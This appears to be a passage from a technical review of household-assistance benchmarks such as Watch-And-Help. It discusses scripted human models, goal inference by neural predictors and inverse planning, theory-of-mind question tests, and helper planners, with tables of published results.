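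This is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.2 to 0.9 points, so the raters may have found people clearly more human-like. They also rated the real people below 4 ("agree"), which suggests that the videos made human-likeness hard to judge. Raters commented that people didn't look in unlikely places or keep going back and forth between rooms, while the planner sometimes searched rooms in a strange order. Puig and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality and random sampling. The planner's uniform starting belief probably contributes too, since people already know roughly where wine glasses are kept.

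For the other comparison, six people controlled the main agent, with the same view of the home and the same commands as the planner. Two people performed each task. The participants were slightly faster than the planner on average, but again the difference was not significant (p = .11). However, they knew the exact goal and were told to finish as fast as possible. The planner works this way too, but most people don't when they set a table. Two agents can also take the same number of steps but do quite different things along the way, and a helper that has to infer the goal depends on those details.

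Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested how well eight models of human behaviour predicted individual actions. They recorded five people building houses in a game based on Minecraft. Their main measure was cross entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual next action, so lower is better. They also measured how much of a house each model built alone.

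| Model of the person | Cross entropy, person building alone | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (tree search with a network trained by trial and error) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Tree search guided by behaviour cloning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the AlphaZero model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 15% for behaviour cloning. But behaviour cloning built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. This supports Puig and colleagues' worry about imitation. The combined model predicted people's actions almost as well as behaviour cloning and built almost as fast as people did.

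Unlike this AlphaZero model, the Watch-And-Help planner has a deliberately limited search and works at about human speed. But the Minecraft results show that a model can reach the goal very well and still predict people's next actions poorly. They also suggest that recordings of people could improve the household planner by guiding its tree search.

### What the script leaves out

The main agent replans when the helper changes something in the home, but it doesn't predict what the helper will do next. In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, it goes back to a cabinet for an apple the helper has already taken. Anyone who had left the room could make this mistake, but a person who knew the helper was also collecting apples might look at the table first.

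The main agent doesn't yield to the helper. If a helper with the wrong goal puts a wine glass in the dishwasher, the main agent takes it out again, and the two can repeat this until time runs out. In trials with people, one player broke such a loop by placing everything else first and coming back for the glass at the end. The planner also keeps the same goal throughout the episode, so it never substitutes water glasses for wine glasses.

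The scripted person also doesn't teach or signal, although the human in an assistance game has reason to do both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a navigation task, where a robot watched a demonstration and inferred which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert acting only for its own reward went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other valuable area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from the instructive demonstrations on all three measures.

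In the kitchen, a person who wants the helper to understand their goal might put the wine glass on the table first, even if the plates are closer, because the glass is a better clue. The scripted person's planner would take whichever order its search rated as faster. A benchmark with this partner therefore can't test whether a helper uses such hints well.

A helper tuned to a partner that never teaches may still be a sensible choice for real homes. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, considered the case where it is unclear whether a person is teaching a robot or just doing the task. They proved that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, a robot that takes the person's actions literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about which the person is doing. Their experiments with human data support the result.

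### One planner in several roles

The benchmark also uses the main agent's planner for most other jobs. Puig and colleagues generated the demonstrations by running it alone. In the original test, the strongest helper working from inferred goals uses nearly the same planner, with its own view of the home. Zhang and colleagues later used that helper as a baseline. In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues' helper uses the built-in planner for inverse planning. It predicts what the main agent would do for each candidate goal and rejects a goal when the observed action isn't in the predicted plan.

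The test is circular because the helper assumes that the main agent plans in a certain way, and the designers have made sure that it does. A high score shows that the helper can infer the goals of an agent that plans as it expects, which may be easier than inferring a person's goals. If someone sets out the plates and only then remembers the forks, a helper that expects efficient planning could conclude from the delay that they don't need forks.

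*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that have a correct model of how a person is irrational with robots that always assume the same standard kind of noisy rationality. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't see the larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will infer that they value the small reward almost as much as the large one.

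In theory, small biases in a person's behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed such biases in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they chose them to be as harmful as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit.

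Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect directly in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their method infers goals by assuming a planner that searches for a while, acts on a partial plan and then searches again. They tested it first on data from that planner, then on data from other sources. The table gives the share of cases in which the method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the observations. Doors, Keys & Gems is a maze with three possible goals, and in Block Words an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

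| Source of the observed actions | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed planner | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| The same planner with a much smaller search budget | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Agent trained by trial and error | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

With real people, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in one task and six points higher in the other. The assumed planner examines 38 states on average before it acts, while the version with the smaller budget examines only eight. The smaller-budget version behaves more randomly, so its goals would be harder to infer even with the right model. These results suggest that circularity doesn't make the scores meaningless, but five people and a handful of goals are too few to estimate its effect in a benchmark with hundreds of possible goals.

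Puig and colleagues argue that a scripted partner lets researchers control its goal and level of rationality, and lets other teams repeat the test with the same partner. It also makes large tests practical. In their trials with people, each participant completed seven or eight episodes, so the 500 runs for one helper on one test set would take about 67 participants. They therefore train and compare helpers with the scripted partner and check a smaller set of tasks with people. The helpers ranked in the same order in both.

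The argument is convincing when the helpers being compared make no assumptions about how the main agent plans. It is weaker for Online Watch-And-Help, where some helpers use the main agent's own planner to infer its goal and others don't, so circularity could affect the helpers' ranking as well as their scores.

Some newer benchmarks replace the planner with a language model. In *COOPERA* (2025), the model creates a person with a job, preferences and personality traits, then chooses what this person wants to do each hour based on what they did earlier. The simulated people can also react to the robot and give it feedback. *PACT* (2026) has ten such people, whom a robot observes over several days. Unlike people simulated with the planner, these people can change their intentions. *PACT* also reports that their habits are distinguishable, but this doesn't show that they are realistic.

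*SimBench* (2025) found that even the best of 45 language models had limited ability to simulate human behaviour. Its 20 datasets cover how groups respond, so the results may have little bearing on how one person searches a kitchen. Models have also improved since. Using language models could also reintroduce the circularity, if one model plays the person and a similar one predicts what that person will do.

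Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight models of a person, then tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with tree search guided by behaviour cloning did best overall, and one of them significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed. This check would work for household benchmarks too. In Watch-And-Help, researchers could keep the helper's planner and give the main agent a different one, such as one that starts with realistic beliefs about where people keep their glasses.

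## Inferring the goal from one demonstration

In the recording described earlier, the main agent closes a drawer that holds only forks, then puts two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The helper has to infer that the goal is to put these three objects on the table. A neural network trained on thousands of recordings with known goals can do this. Another method is inverse planning, which estimates how likely the main agent's actions would be under each possible goal. Puig and colleagues used a neural network for the Watch stage.

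### A network that predicts counts

The network receives the recording as a series of scene graphs, one for each step, and processes it in four stages:

1. A Transformer, a type of network that relates every element of its input to all the others, encodes the visible objects. Each object becomes a list of 128 numbers, and the network averages these lists into one for the whole scene.
2. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running memory from one step to the next, goes through the scenes in order. This allows the network to register that a plate was in the cabinet earlier and is on the table now.
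3. The network averages the LSTM's outputs over all the steps, so that long and short recordings end up in the same form.
4. Thirty classifiers, one for each predicate, choose a count.

Puig and colleagues scored the predictions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted items that belong to the true goal, and recall is the share of items in the true goal that the network predicted. They also trained versions of the network with different input. The last two columns of the table show the scores as errors per 100 items in the true goals.

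| Input and test set | Precision | Recall | Missed items | Unwanted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes, test-1 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 4 | 17 |
| Last scene only, test-1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 25 | 20 |
| Main agent's actions, test-1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| All scenes, test-2 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 36 | 30 |
| Chance | 0.08 | 0.09 | 91 | 104 |

The last scene alone is a good clue to the goal, although it doesn't show which objects the main agent moved. Adding the rest of the recording reduces missed items from 25 to 4, but unwanted items only from 20 to 17.

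Both kinds of error almost disappear when the network is given the actions as input. A command such as "put plate 12 on table 31" names the object and its destination, and the planner that produced the recordings only picks up objects it needs. Counting the "put" commands would probably score about as well as the network. The hard part of the Watch stage is therefore recognising what the main agent did from a series of scenes. Once that is known, there is little left to infer about its goal. A robot with a camera would find this recognition even harder, since it isn't given a list of the person's actions.

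On test-2, where each goal combines two activities, the network misses more than a third of the goal, which fits the overfitting described earlier.

### What unwanted items do to a helper

On test-1, most of the network's errors are unwanted items. It adds about one to a goal with six items. The helper's planner treats every item in the predicted goal as certain, so the helper may search the whole kitchen for an unwanted fork while the main agent is still looking for the wine glass. If the network misses an item, the main agent has to fetch it alone, as it would without a helper. An unwanted item can leave the main agent worse off than having no helper. For example, the helper may put a cupcake in the fridge when the main agent wants it on the table.

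A designer could accept a predicted item only when its classifier is confident, which would raise precision and lower recall. Many helpers would probably benefit from this trade, but F1, the most common combined score, would not show it. F1, which Puig and colleagues later used for Online Watch-And-Help, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the network's F1 of 0.90 on test-1 would be the same if the two values were swapped.

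Such errors can lead to more failed tasks. On test-2, the main agent completed 95.4% of the tasks alone but 88.6% with the planner-based helper acting on the network's predictions, so the failure rate more than doubled. The helper still gave an average speedup of 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the drop in performance from test-1 to the less accurate predictions.

### Inverse planning

A planner goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from actions back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as a model of how people work out what others are trying to do. It uses Bayes' rule:

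P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

- P(goal) is the prior, the probability of a goal before the helper has observed anything. It can include common sense, for example that hardly anyone puts an apple in the dishwasher.
- P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as the main agent did. It also depends on the state of the home and on what the agent believes about it.
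- P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the probability of the goal given what the main agent has done so far.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The helper multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

Suppose the helper considers three possible goals for the recording and at first gives slightly more weight to forks, because people who put out plates usually want forks too. It then sees the main agent close the drawer without taking a fork and later carry a plate to the table. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

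| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of leaving the forks | Posterior | Likelihood of carrying the plate to the table | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plates and a wine glass on the table | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Two plates and two forks on the table | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Two plates and a wine glass in the dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

After the drawer, the products are 0.24, 0.05 and 0.16, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each by 0.45 gives the first posterior. This becomes the prior for the next action, and the calculation repeats.

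The true goal is now well ahead, although the main agent has not touched a wine glass yet. Much of this lead comes from the agent leaving the forks in the drawer, since someone who wanted forks would probably have taken them. A method that only counts delivered objects would miss this evidence. The likelihood of 0.1 allows for an agent that plans to come back for the forks later.

The last scene of the recording rules out both wrong goals, because there are no forks on the table and the dishwasher is empty. Inverse planning therefore helps less in the Watch stage, where every recording is complete, than it would if the recordings stopped halfway.

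### Where the likelihoods come from

In a real system, the likelihoods come from a model of how the main agent chooses its actions, usually a planner. The simplest approach is to plan for each goal and check whether the observed actions fit. In *Plan recognition as planning* (2009), Ramírez and Geffner keep the goals for which an optimal plan is consistent with the observations. This needs no library of typical plans, but such a strict test can discard the true goal after one suboptimal action. A probabilistic method can make that goal less likely without ruling it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a planner that acts on partial plans, so even a failed plan can be evidence of the agent's goal.

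In *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) compared inverse planning directly with trained networks. They created 500 short animations in which two simple shapes move around walls and push objects. A shape's goal may be, for example, to reach a landmark, move an object to one, or help or hinder the other shape. Ullman and colleagues had already modelled helping and hindering goals with inverse planning in *Help or hinder* (2009).

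The inverse planning method starts with a guess about the shapes' goals, relationship and strength, simulates what would follow, and compares the result with the animation. The likelihood of the guess is exp(−β × D), where D is the total distance between simulated and observed positions and β sets how quickly the likelihood falls as D grows. With β = 1, a guess with a total distance of 2 is given about 20 times the likelihood of one with a distance of 5. The method then revises the guess using a stretch of the animation, preferably one where the simulation didn't match.

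| Method | True goal ranked first | True goal in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99.5% |
| Inverse planning | 87% | 91% |
| Graph network | 48.5% | 80.5% |
| Two-level LSTM | 40.5% | 73.5% |

The networks did much better when they had three guesses, so they often ranked the right goal second or third. The comparison favours inverse planning in two ways. The networks had only 320 training animations, and the inverse planner used the same planner and physics engine that had generated the animations, which is the circularity described in the previous section. But people did better than the inverse planner without having either the planner or the physics engine.

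### The cost of considering every goal

A basic inverse planner needs at least one plan for every candidate goal, and the number of goals grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Setting the table involves four predicates, so if each count can range from zero to three, there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible goals. Preparing a meal involves eight predicates, which gives 65,535 possible goals. The learned predictor needs only one more classifier for each additional predicate.

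Running the main agent's planner once for each of the 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help, at 0.05 seconds per plan, would take a helper 33 seconds after every action it observed. Allowing for different beliefs about where things are would take even longer, since an agent that thinks the glasses are in the fridge acts differently from one that thinks they are in a cabinet. Such a delay may be acceptable in the Watch stage, where the recording is finished before the helper has to act, but it would be far too long for a helper that infers the goal during the chore.

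One remedy is to plan only for goals that a faster method has proposed. Netanyahu and colleagues get their first guesses from simple cues, such as how close an object ended up to each landmark. Their method still runs roughly a hundred simulations per animation, because it starts with 15 guesses and revises them over six rounds. NOPA, the 2023 follow-up to Watch-And-Help, uses a neural network to propose goals.

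The 30 classifiers save time by predicting each predicate separately instead of evaluating whole goals, but this is also a weakness. Suppose the evidence is evenly split between two plates on the table and two plates in the dishwasher. Inverse planning can give each goal a probability of one half. The classifiers may predict neither predicate, or predict both and send the helper after four plates.

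### Tests of goals and beliefs in VirtualHome

Several later tests consist of questions about people in simulated homes and don't require a helper to act. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 600 questions based on 134 videos of a person looking for an object. The videos were made in VirtualHome-Social and show 36 actions on average. Each question comes with part of a video and a text describing the apartment and the person's actions. Half of the questions are about goals and half about beliefs, and all have two possible answers.

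In one example, Emily walks into the kitchen and past a wine glass on a table. She opens a cabinet, closes it and heads for another. The question is whether she is looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is more likely, because the video shows that she could have taken the wine glass and the text states that there is a cupcake in the microwave.

The table gives accuracy on three of the seven question types and on the whole test. BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' method, and GPT-4V was OpenAI's leading model for images at the time.

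| Question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person believe, when the object is in the container they are about to open? | 95.8% | 94% | 88% |
| What does the person believe, when the object is not there? | 96.7% | 13% | 68% |
| What is the person looking for, after they close a container without taking anything? | 83.3% | 4% | 72% |
| All questions | 93.0% | 44.0% | 76.7% |

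Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4V was systematically wrong on the second and third types. It confused what the person believed with what was true. When someone opened a container and took nothing, it probably assumed they wanted something inside, as Jin and colleagues suggest. In the drawer example, a helper with this flaw would conclude the main agent wanted forks.

BIP-ALM is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner. It converts the video and the text into predicates such as IN(apple, fridge) and turns the two answers into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. A small language model, trained on recordings of simulated people, estimates how likely each observed action is under each hypothesis. The method multiplies the estimates for each hypothesis and compares the two products. If three actions are each twice as likely under the hypothesis that Emily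 wants a cupcake as under the other, they favor it by eight to one. This avoids a search for every goal, but the estimates can be wrong where the language model is bad at planning.

Jin and colleagues also trained a video model with 13 billion parameters on their 1,000 training videos, but overall it did no better than chance. Networks can learn to infer goals, since the Watch-And-Help predictor did well on test-1. But that predictor had five times as many recordings, received scene graphs rather than video, and learned from the same kind of answer that the test required, while the video model had no example questions to train on.

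Inferring beliefs is useful to a helper even when it knows the goal. If the main agent is heading for the fridge to get wine and the wine is in a cabinet, the helper can open the cabinet. The questions are otherwise much easier than the Watch stage, because they concern one object and offer two answers, while a helper with 255 possible goals for the dinner table isn't given a short list to choose from.

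### Letting a language model set up the inference

BIP-ALM has a fixed structure that suits one person looking for one object. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on interactions between two people, again with video and text. Some of its questions concern what one person thinks about the other's mind. Someone who takes a glass off the table while another person is setting it may be trying to hinder them, or may have misunderstood their goal and believe they are helping. BIP-ALM scored 33.9% on this test. Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP, which they designed for such interactions, scored 76.6%. Liu and colleagues criticise the test's data as not authentic enough.

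Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *AutoToM* to work on new tests without a redesign for each one. A language model first selects the variables to include in the inference, such as the person's goal, belief or observations. It then proposes a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or includes one more earlier step.

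To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, AutoToM gives each version of the inference a score:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0.69 when two answers are equally likely and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. The constant α lowers the scores of larger versions to account for their extra computation. In one of the paper's examples, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and it is unclear whether the florist noticed. A version that considers only what she might have observed gives each answer 50%, for a score of −0.73. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her next action. She starts arranging the roses for a customer, which suggests that she still believes they are fresh.

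With GPT-4o as its language model, the first version of AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 44.0% and 63.6% for GPT-4o alone. On MMToM-QA, it nearly matched BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues had built for that test. AutoToM's mistakes could matter more in a household, because its probabilities become unreliable when several hypotheses are similar, and "two plates and two forks" is very similar to "three plates and three forks".

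The version of *AutoToM* published at NeurIPS (2025) also reports confidence estimates similar to people's. A helper could use these to decide whether it knows enough to act. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) combines language models with inverse planning differently. It trains a small model on VirtualHome data and uses it to guide models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy increased with the size of the large model.

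### Results from 2026

*MindZero* includes the most recent scores on MMToM-QA. Its table compares language models answering alone, the same models used within AutoToM, and small models trained with MindZero, which rewards them for proposing goals and beliefs that explain the observed actions.

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM | After MindZero training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 34.8% | 51.0% | 77.8% |
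| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.3% | 54.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.8% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 54.5% | 67.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | – |

Large language models have improved since GPT-4V. GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% when it could reason at length before answering, though longer reasoning made no real difference for the largest Qwen3 model. Explicit inverse planning still raised every model's score by 12 to 16 percentage points. Even the best result is 13 points below the 93% that people scored, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are about a year old, so current models may have closed some of this gap.

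The small trained models come close to the best systems with much less computation. After training, the smallest Llama model needed 4.4 trillion operations, compared with 23.4 trillion as part of AutoToM. Some of the gain may be specific to this test, though. In at least half of the goal questions, the right answer is an object the person hasn't seen yet, and the wrong one is an object they have seen and left alone. MindZero's training questions about goals also paired an object the person had seen with one they hadn't. A model could do well on these by always choosing the unseen object. This is often sensible, but a helper couldn't use it to work out how many plates to fetch.

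### Choosing between the methods

For the Watch stage as Puig and colleagues designed it, a learned predictor is a better choice than inverse planning if the test goals resemble the training goals. The recordings are complete, thousands of them are labeled with the correct goal, and the network needs only one quick pass. If the helper also receives the main agent's actions, the predictor's scores of 0.99 leave inverse planning almost no room to improve on them.

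Inverse planning is more useful when the helper has to infer the goal from an unfinished chore, when the person's search gives clues to it, or when the goal is a combination missing from the training data. It needs a short list of candidate goals and a reasonable model of how the person behaves. If the model is poor, inverse planning can become confident in the wrong goal, and more observations may make this worse.

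Test-2 would be a good place to combine the network with an inverse planner. The network could propose several complete goals, including some that join two activities, and the planner could check which one best explains the recording. If the main agent sets the table and then puts juice in the fridge, a goal with only tableware would explain the second step badly, even if the two activities rarely occurred together in training. The results from *PHASE* suggest that this could work, since the networks there often had the right goal among their top three and their main weakness was ranking.

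## Planning help once a goal has been inferred

Even if the helper correctly infers, for example, that the main agent wants two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table, it still has to decide which object to fetch and find the commands that will get it there. Puig and colleagues split this problem into two levels because searching or learning directly over single commands is difficult. An agent has many commands to choose from, often with strict preconditions, sees only part of the home, and gets little feedback before an object reaches its destination.

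The upper level of the helper's planner chooses an unmet predicate, such as a plate being on the dinner table, as the next subgoal. The lower level chooses the next command for reaching that subgoal. The helper makes both choices again at every step, so it can drop a subgoal that the main agent has just completed.

### Three designs

Each level can be a planner or a learned policy. The first helpers used three combinations:

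| Helper | Choosing the subgoal | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planner | Monte Carlo tree search | Regression planning |
| Hybrid | Learned policy | Regression planning |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Learned policy | Learned policy |

The helper's hierarchical planner works almost exactly like the main agent's, except that when the helper is given the true goal, it also uses the main agent's plan. If the main agent is going for plate 12, for example, the helper removes that plate from its options and fetches plate 52 instead. When the helper has to infer the goal, it doesn't use the main agent's plan, so both agents may go for plate 12, and the slower one makes a wasted trip.

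The hybrid's policy chooses only classes, such as "plate" and "dinner table". The helper then picks an object of that class at random, so it may ignore a plate on the counter and fetch one from another room. The tree search chooses a particular plate and can take its distance into account.

In the fully learned helper, the lower level picks a type of action (open, close, grab, put, walk or follow) and an object. The simulator ignores invalid combinations, so each one wastes a step.

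### Training the learned policies

Both policies are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The subgoal policy gets +2 whenever either agent satisfies a goal predicate and loses 0.1 at every step. A chore with six objects earns 12 points however the agents divide the work, so once they can complete it, the helper can improve its score only by making them finish sooner. The subgoal policy is trained first alone and then with the main agent, with the regression planner carrying out the subgoals it chooses. In Puig and colleagues' released code, the helper can teleport to its destination in the first stage of training and must walk in the second.

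The policy for commands trains alone on one predicate at a time. It gets a reward of 0.05 for being close to the right object or destination, and 10 for grabbing the right object or putting it in the right place. It learns to grab objects over 100,000 episodes, then uses that grabbing policy while learning to place them over another 26,000. The fully learned helper combines the two policies, which were never trained together.

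### Results on test-1

Two oracles show how much room for improvement the helpers had. In the first, the hierarchical planner controls the helper and is given the true goal and every object's location. In the second, the main agent is also given every object's location. No helper could be expected to match the second oracle, because part of its advantage comes from the main agent's extra information. Both oracles use a planner that accepts suboptimal plans, so neither is a strict upper limit.

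Apart from the oracles, the planner with the true goal did best. The planner and the hybrid also helped effectively with goals inferred from the recording, but a planner with a random goal hindered the main agent more than it helped. The fully learned helper did no better than one that chose commands at random, and the random helper made no significant difference to the main agent (p = .17). In Communicative Watch-And-Help, adding a second planner cut the number of steps by 33%, a speedup of 0.48, which gives an idea of how much a planner with the true goal can save.

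Wrong guesses about the goal may explain only part of the gap between the planner's results with true and inferred goals, because the version with the true goal also uses the main agent's plan to avoid that agent's next subgoal. Running this version without the plan would separate the two effects.

In the 2020 experiments, the fully learned helper usually picked up the right object but failed to put it in the right place. It chose subgoals with the same policy that worked well in the hybrid, so the problem was in carrying out those subgoals.

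The regression planner had the preconditions and effects of every command built in, while the policy had to learn them by trial and error. The planner also used a belief about the whole home, whereas the policy received only the objects in view and had to rely on memory for the rest. A helper that has found a plate in the living room can no longer see the dinner table, which may be one reason placing was harder than grabbing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a planner would carry out subgoals better than a policy with the same information.

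### Later learned policies

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) also used VirtualHome and the same goal format, but with a single agent that knew its goal. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to copy 20,000 demonstrations by a regression planner. The trained model completed 87.6% of tasks similar to its training tasks and 58.2% of tasks with new combinations of objects and destinations. A network of the same design without GPT-2's language training completed 90.8% and 47.0%. Neural networks can therefore learn to deliver objects in this simulator, at least when trained on a planner's demonstrations.

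Without demonstrations, two standard reinforcement learning methods completed none of the tasks. The researchers then let an agent explore and relabelled its failures as examples of whatever it had achieved by accident. If it was supposed to put an apple in the fridge but put a plate on the table, the episode became an example of doing that. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks to 46.7%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 53.7%. These tasks differed in difficulty from those in the imitation test, so the results aren't comparable. But the improvement suggests that trial and error can work once the agent has some successes to build on.

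Combining separately trained levels remained a problem. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to help a simulated person move two objects to known destinations. A learned policy chose among skills such as navigating and picking things up. The pair completed 78% of the tasks with perfect skills, but 42% when the researchers substituted learned skills without retraining that policy. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) also reports "hand-off problems" between independently trained skills. Such problems probably don't fully explain the failures in Watch-And-Help, because its placing policy was trained with the grabbing policy.

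Learned helpers can also depend too much on a familiar partner. In Habitat 3.0, a robot trained with a single learned partner succeeded in 98.5% of episodes with that partner, but in only 51% across ten partners, most of them new to it. Robots trained with two to four planner-controlled partners succeeded in 70 to 72% of episodes with the same ten. The Watch-And-Help hybrid trained with the same scripted partner that it later helped in the main test, test 1, so its score there can't show whether it has this weakness.

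When the goal is uncertain, a learned policy may choose subgoals better than a planner. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulated kitchens, with a main agent that couldn't do every part of the chore itself. All the helpers below left the detailed movements to a planner.

| Helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Tree search with the true goal | 59.3% |
| Learned policy with an inferred goal | 48.3% |
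| Tree search with an inferred goal and hand-written rules | 27.4% |
| Tree search with an inferred goal | 17.8% |
| Random actions | 7.4% |

The learned policy trained with the goal inference network's output, including its mistakes, so it could learn when not to rely on that output. It also received the network's internal features instead of a single predicted goal. The Watch-And-Help hybrid had neither advantage, because it trained only with true goals and received one fixed prediction in the test.

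More recent agents often use a language model to choose subgoals. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on Communicative Watch-And-Help, where both agents are given the goal. The pairs needed 40.3 steps on average, compared with 75 for two tree-search planners. Each agent had a small model, fine-tuned to predict how many steps an action would take. The average rose to 52.7 steps without this model, and to 57.6 when GPT-4o made these estimates itself. GPT-4o could apparently work out what the chore required but was poor at estimating how long it would take to get things.

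*LLawCo* (2026) points out that this benchmark has no training set, which makes it harder to develop learned methods for it. Newer models may not need a training set. In *Grounded in Imagination* (2026), pairs of Gemini 3.8 Flash agents averaged 39.8 steps with simple prompting and 39.2 with the paper's own method, which completed all 50 tasks. The 2025 test used only ten tasks, so its averages are roughly comparable with these at best.

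None of these tests repeats the original Help stage. In the tests with language models, both agents are new, so part of the gain may come from a faster main agent rather than from better help. On Online Watch-And-Help, *MindZero* still uses Puig and colleagues' 2023 planner to choose the helper's actions. It is therefore still unclear whether a fully learned helper would now beat the planner on the original task. However, placing objects no longer looks like the main obstacle.

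### How help changes what the main agent knows and where it can go

The main agent often has to search several rooms when it works alone. A helper can search other rooms at the same time, which saves many steps if it finds a needed object and brings it to the table. The original helpers can't send messages, so if a helper finds nothing, the main agent doesn't benefit and may later search the same room.

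The helper can also save time without delivering anything. Puig and colleagues found that when it opened a container, the main agent could see what was inside and update its belief. If a wine glass is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets, the main agent alone opens 2.5 of them on average. If the helper has already opened one and the main agent can see into it, there is a one in four chance that the glass is there and the main agent opens none. Otherwise three cabinets remain, and it opens two on average. The average across both cases is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the main agent opens one fewer cabinet and does less walking.

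This is the main reason a helper acting at random sometimes speeds up the chore, since it can open a useful door without knowing the goal. The hierarchical planner helps in the same way by accident, because it opens containers to find things for itself. A better planner could help this way on purpose, for example by leaving a cabinet open when the main agent is about to need a glass from it.

Moving objects can have the opposite effect, as with the apple that the helper had already taken from a cabinet. This can happen even when the move brings the goal closer. For example, the main agent might see a wine glass in a kitchen cabinet and then go to another room. If the helper takes the glass to the dinner table in the meantime, the main agent will walk back to the kitchen for nothing unless it passes the table first.

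Newer systems try to detect such false beliefs. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares objects' actual locations with its estimate of where the person thinks they are. A language model then selects the objects that matter for the current activity, and the robot tells the person about them. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot steps in only when a false belief is delaying the person. If someone can't find an apple because it is no longer where they think it is, the robot fetches it and hands it over. This avoids unnecessary interruptions, but the person may already have wasted time searching. A helper that moved the object itself could warn the person sooner, because it knows what has changed.

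The original planners don't plan paths, so the helper can also get in the way physically, for example by stopping in a doorway. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) lets the high-level policy choose small movements, such as a step forward or a turn, as well as whole skills, so the agent can move aside when it sees its partner coming.

In a separate Habitat 3.0 task, Puig and colleagues trained a robot to find a simulated person and follow them from one to two metres away. It learned to back away and make room in narrow spaces, but about half of the episodes still ended in a collision. A household helper doesn't have to stay so close, so it could avoid many of these collisions by working in another room.

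## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has no recording to study, so it has to decide how early to act on an uncertain guess. Puig and colleagues made another part of the task easier than in the original benchmark by letting both agents see the whole home. Neither has to search for objects such as plates, and the helper can see all of the main agent's actions, even from another room. The researchers ran each helper three times on 100 test episodes, in two apartments that did not appear in training. The time limit is again 250 steps.

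### Where the 661 goals come from

The designers draw every goal from one of five kinds of chore, but they don't tell the helper what these are.

| Chore | How the designers draw a goal | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three places, each with a plate, a fork and a glass; water or wine glasses; kitchen table or coffee table | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven objects, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
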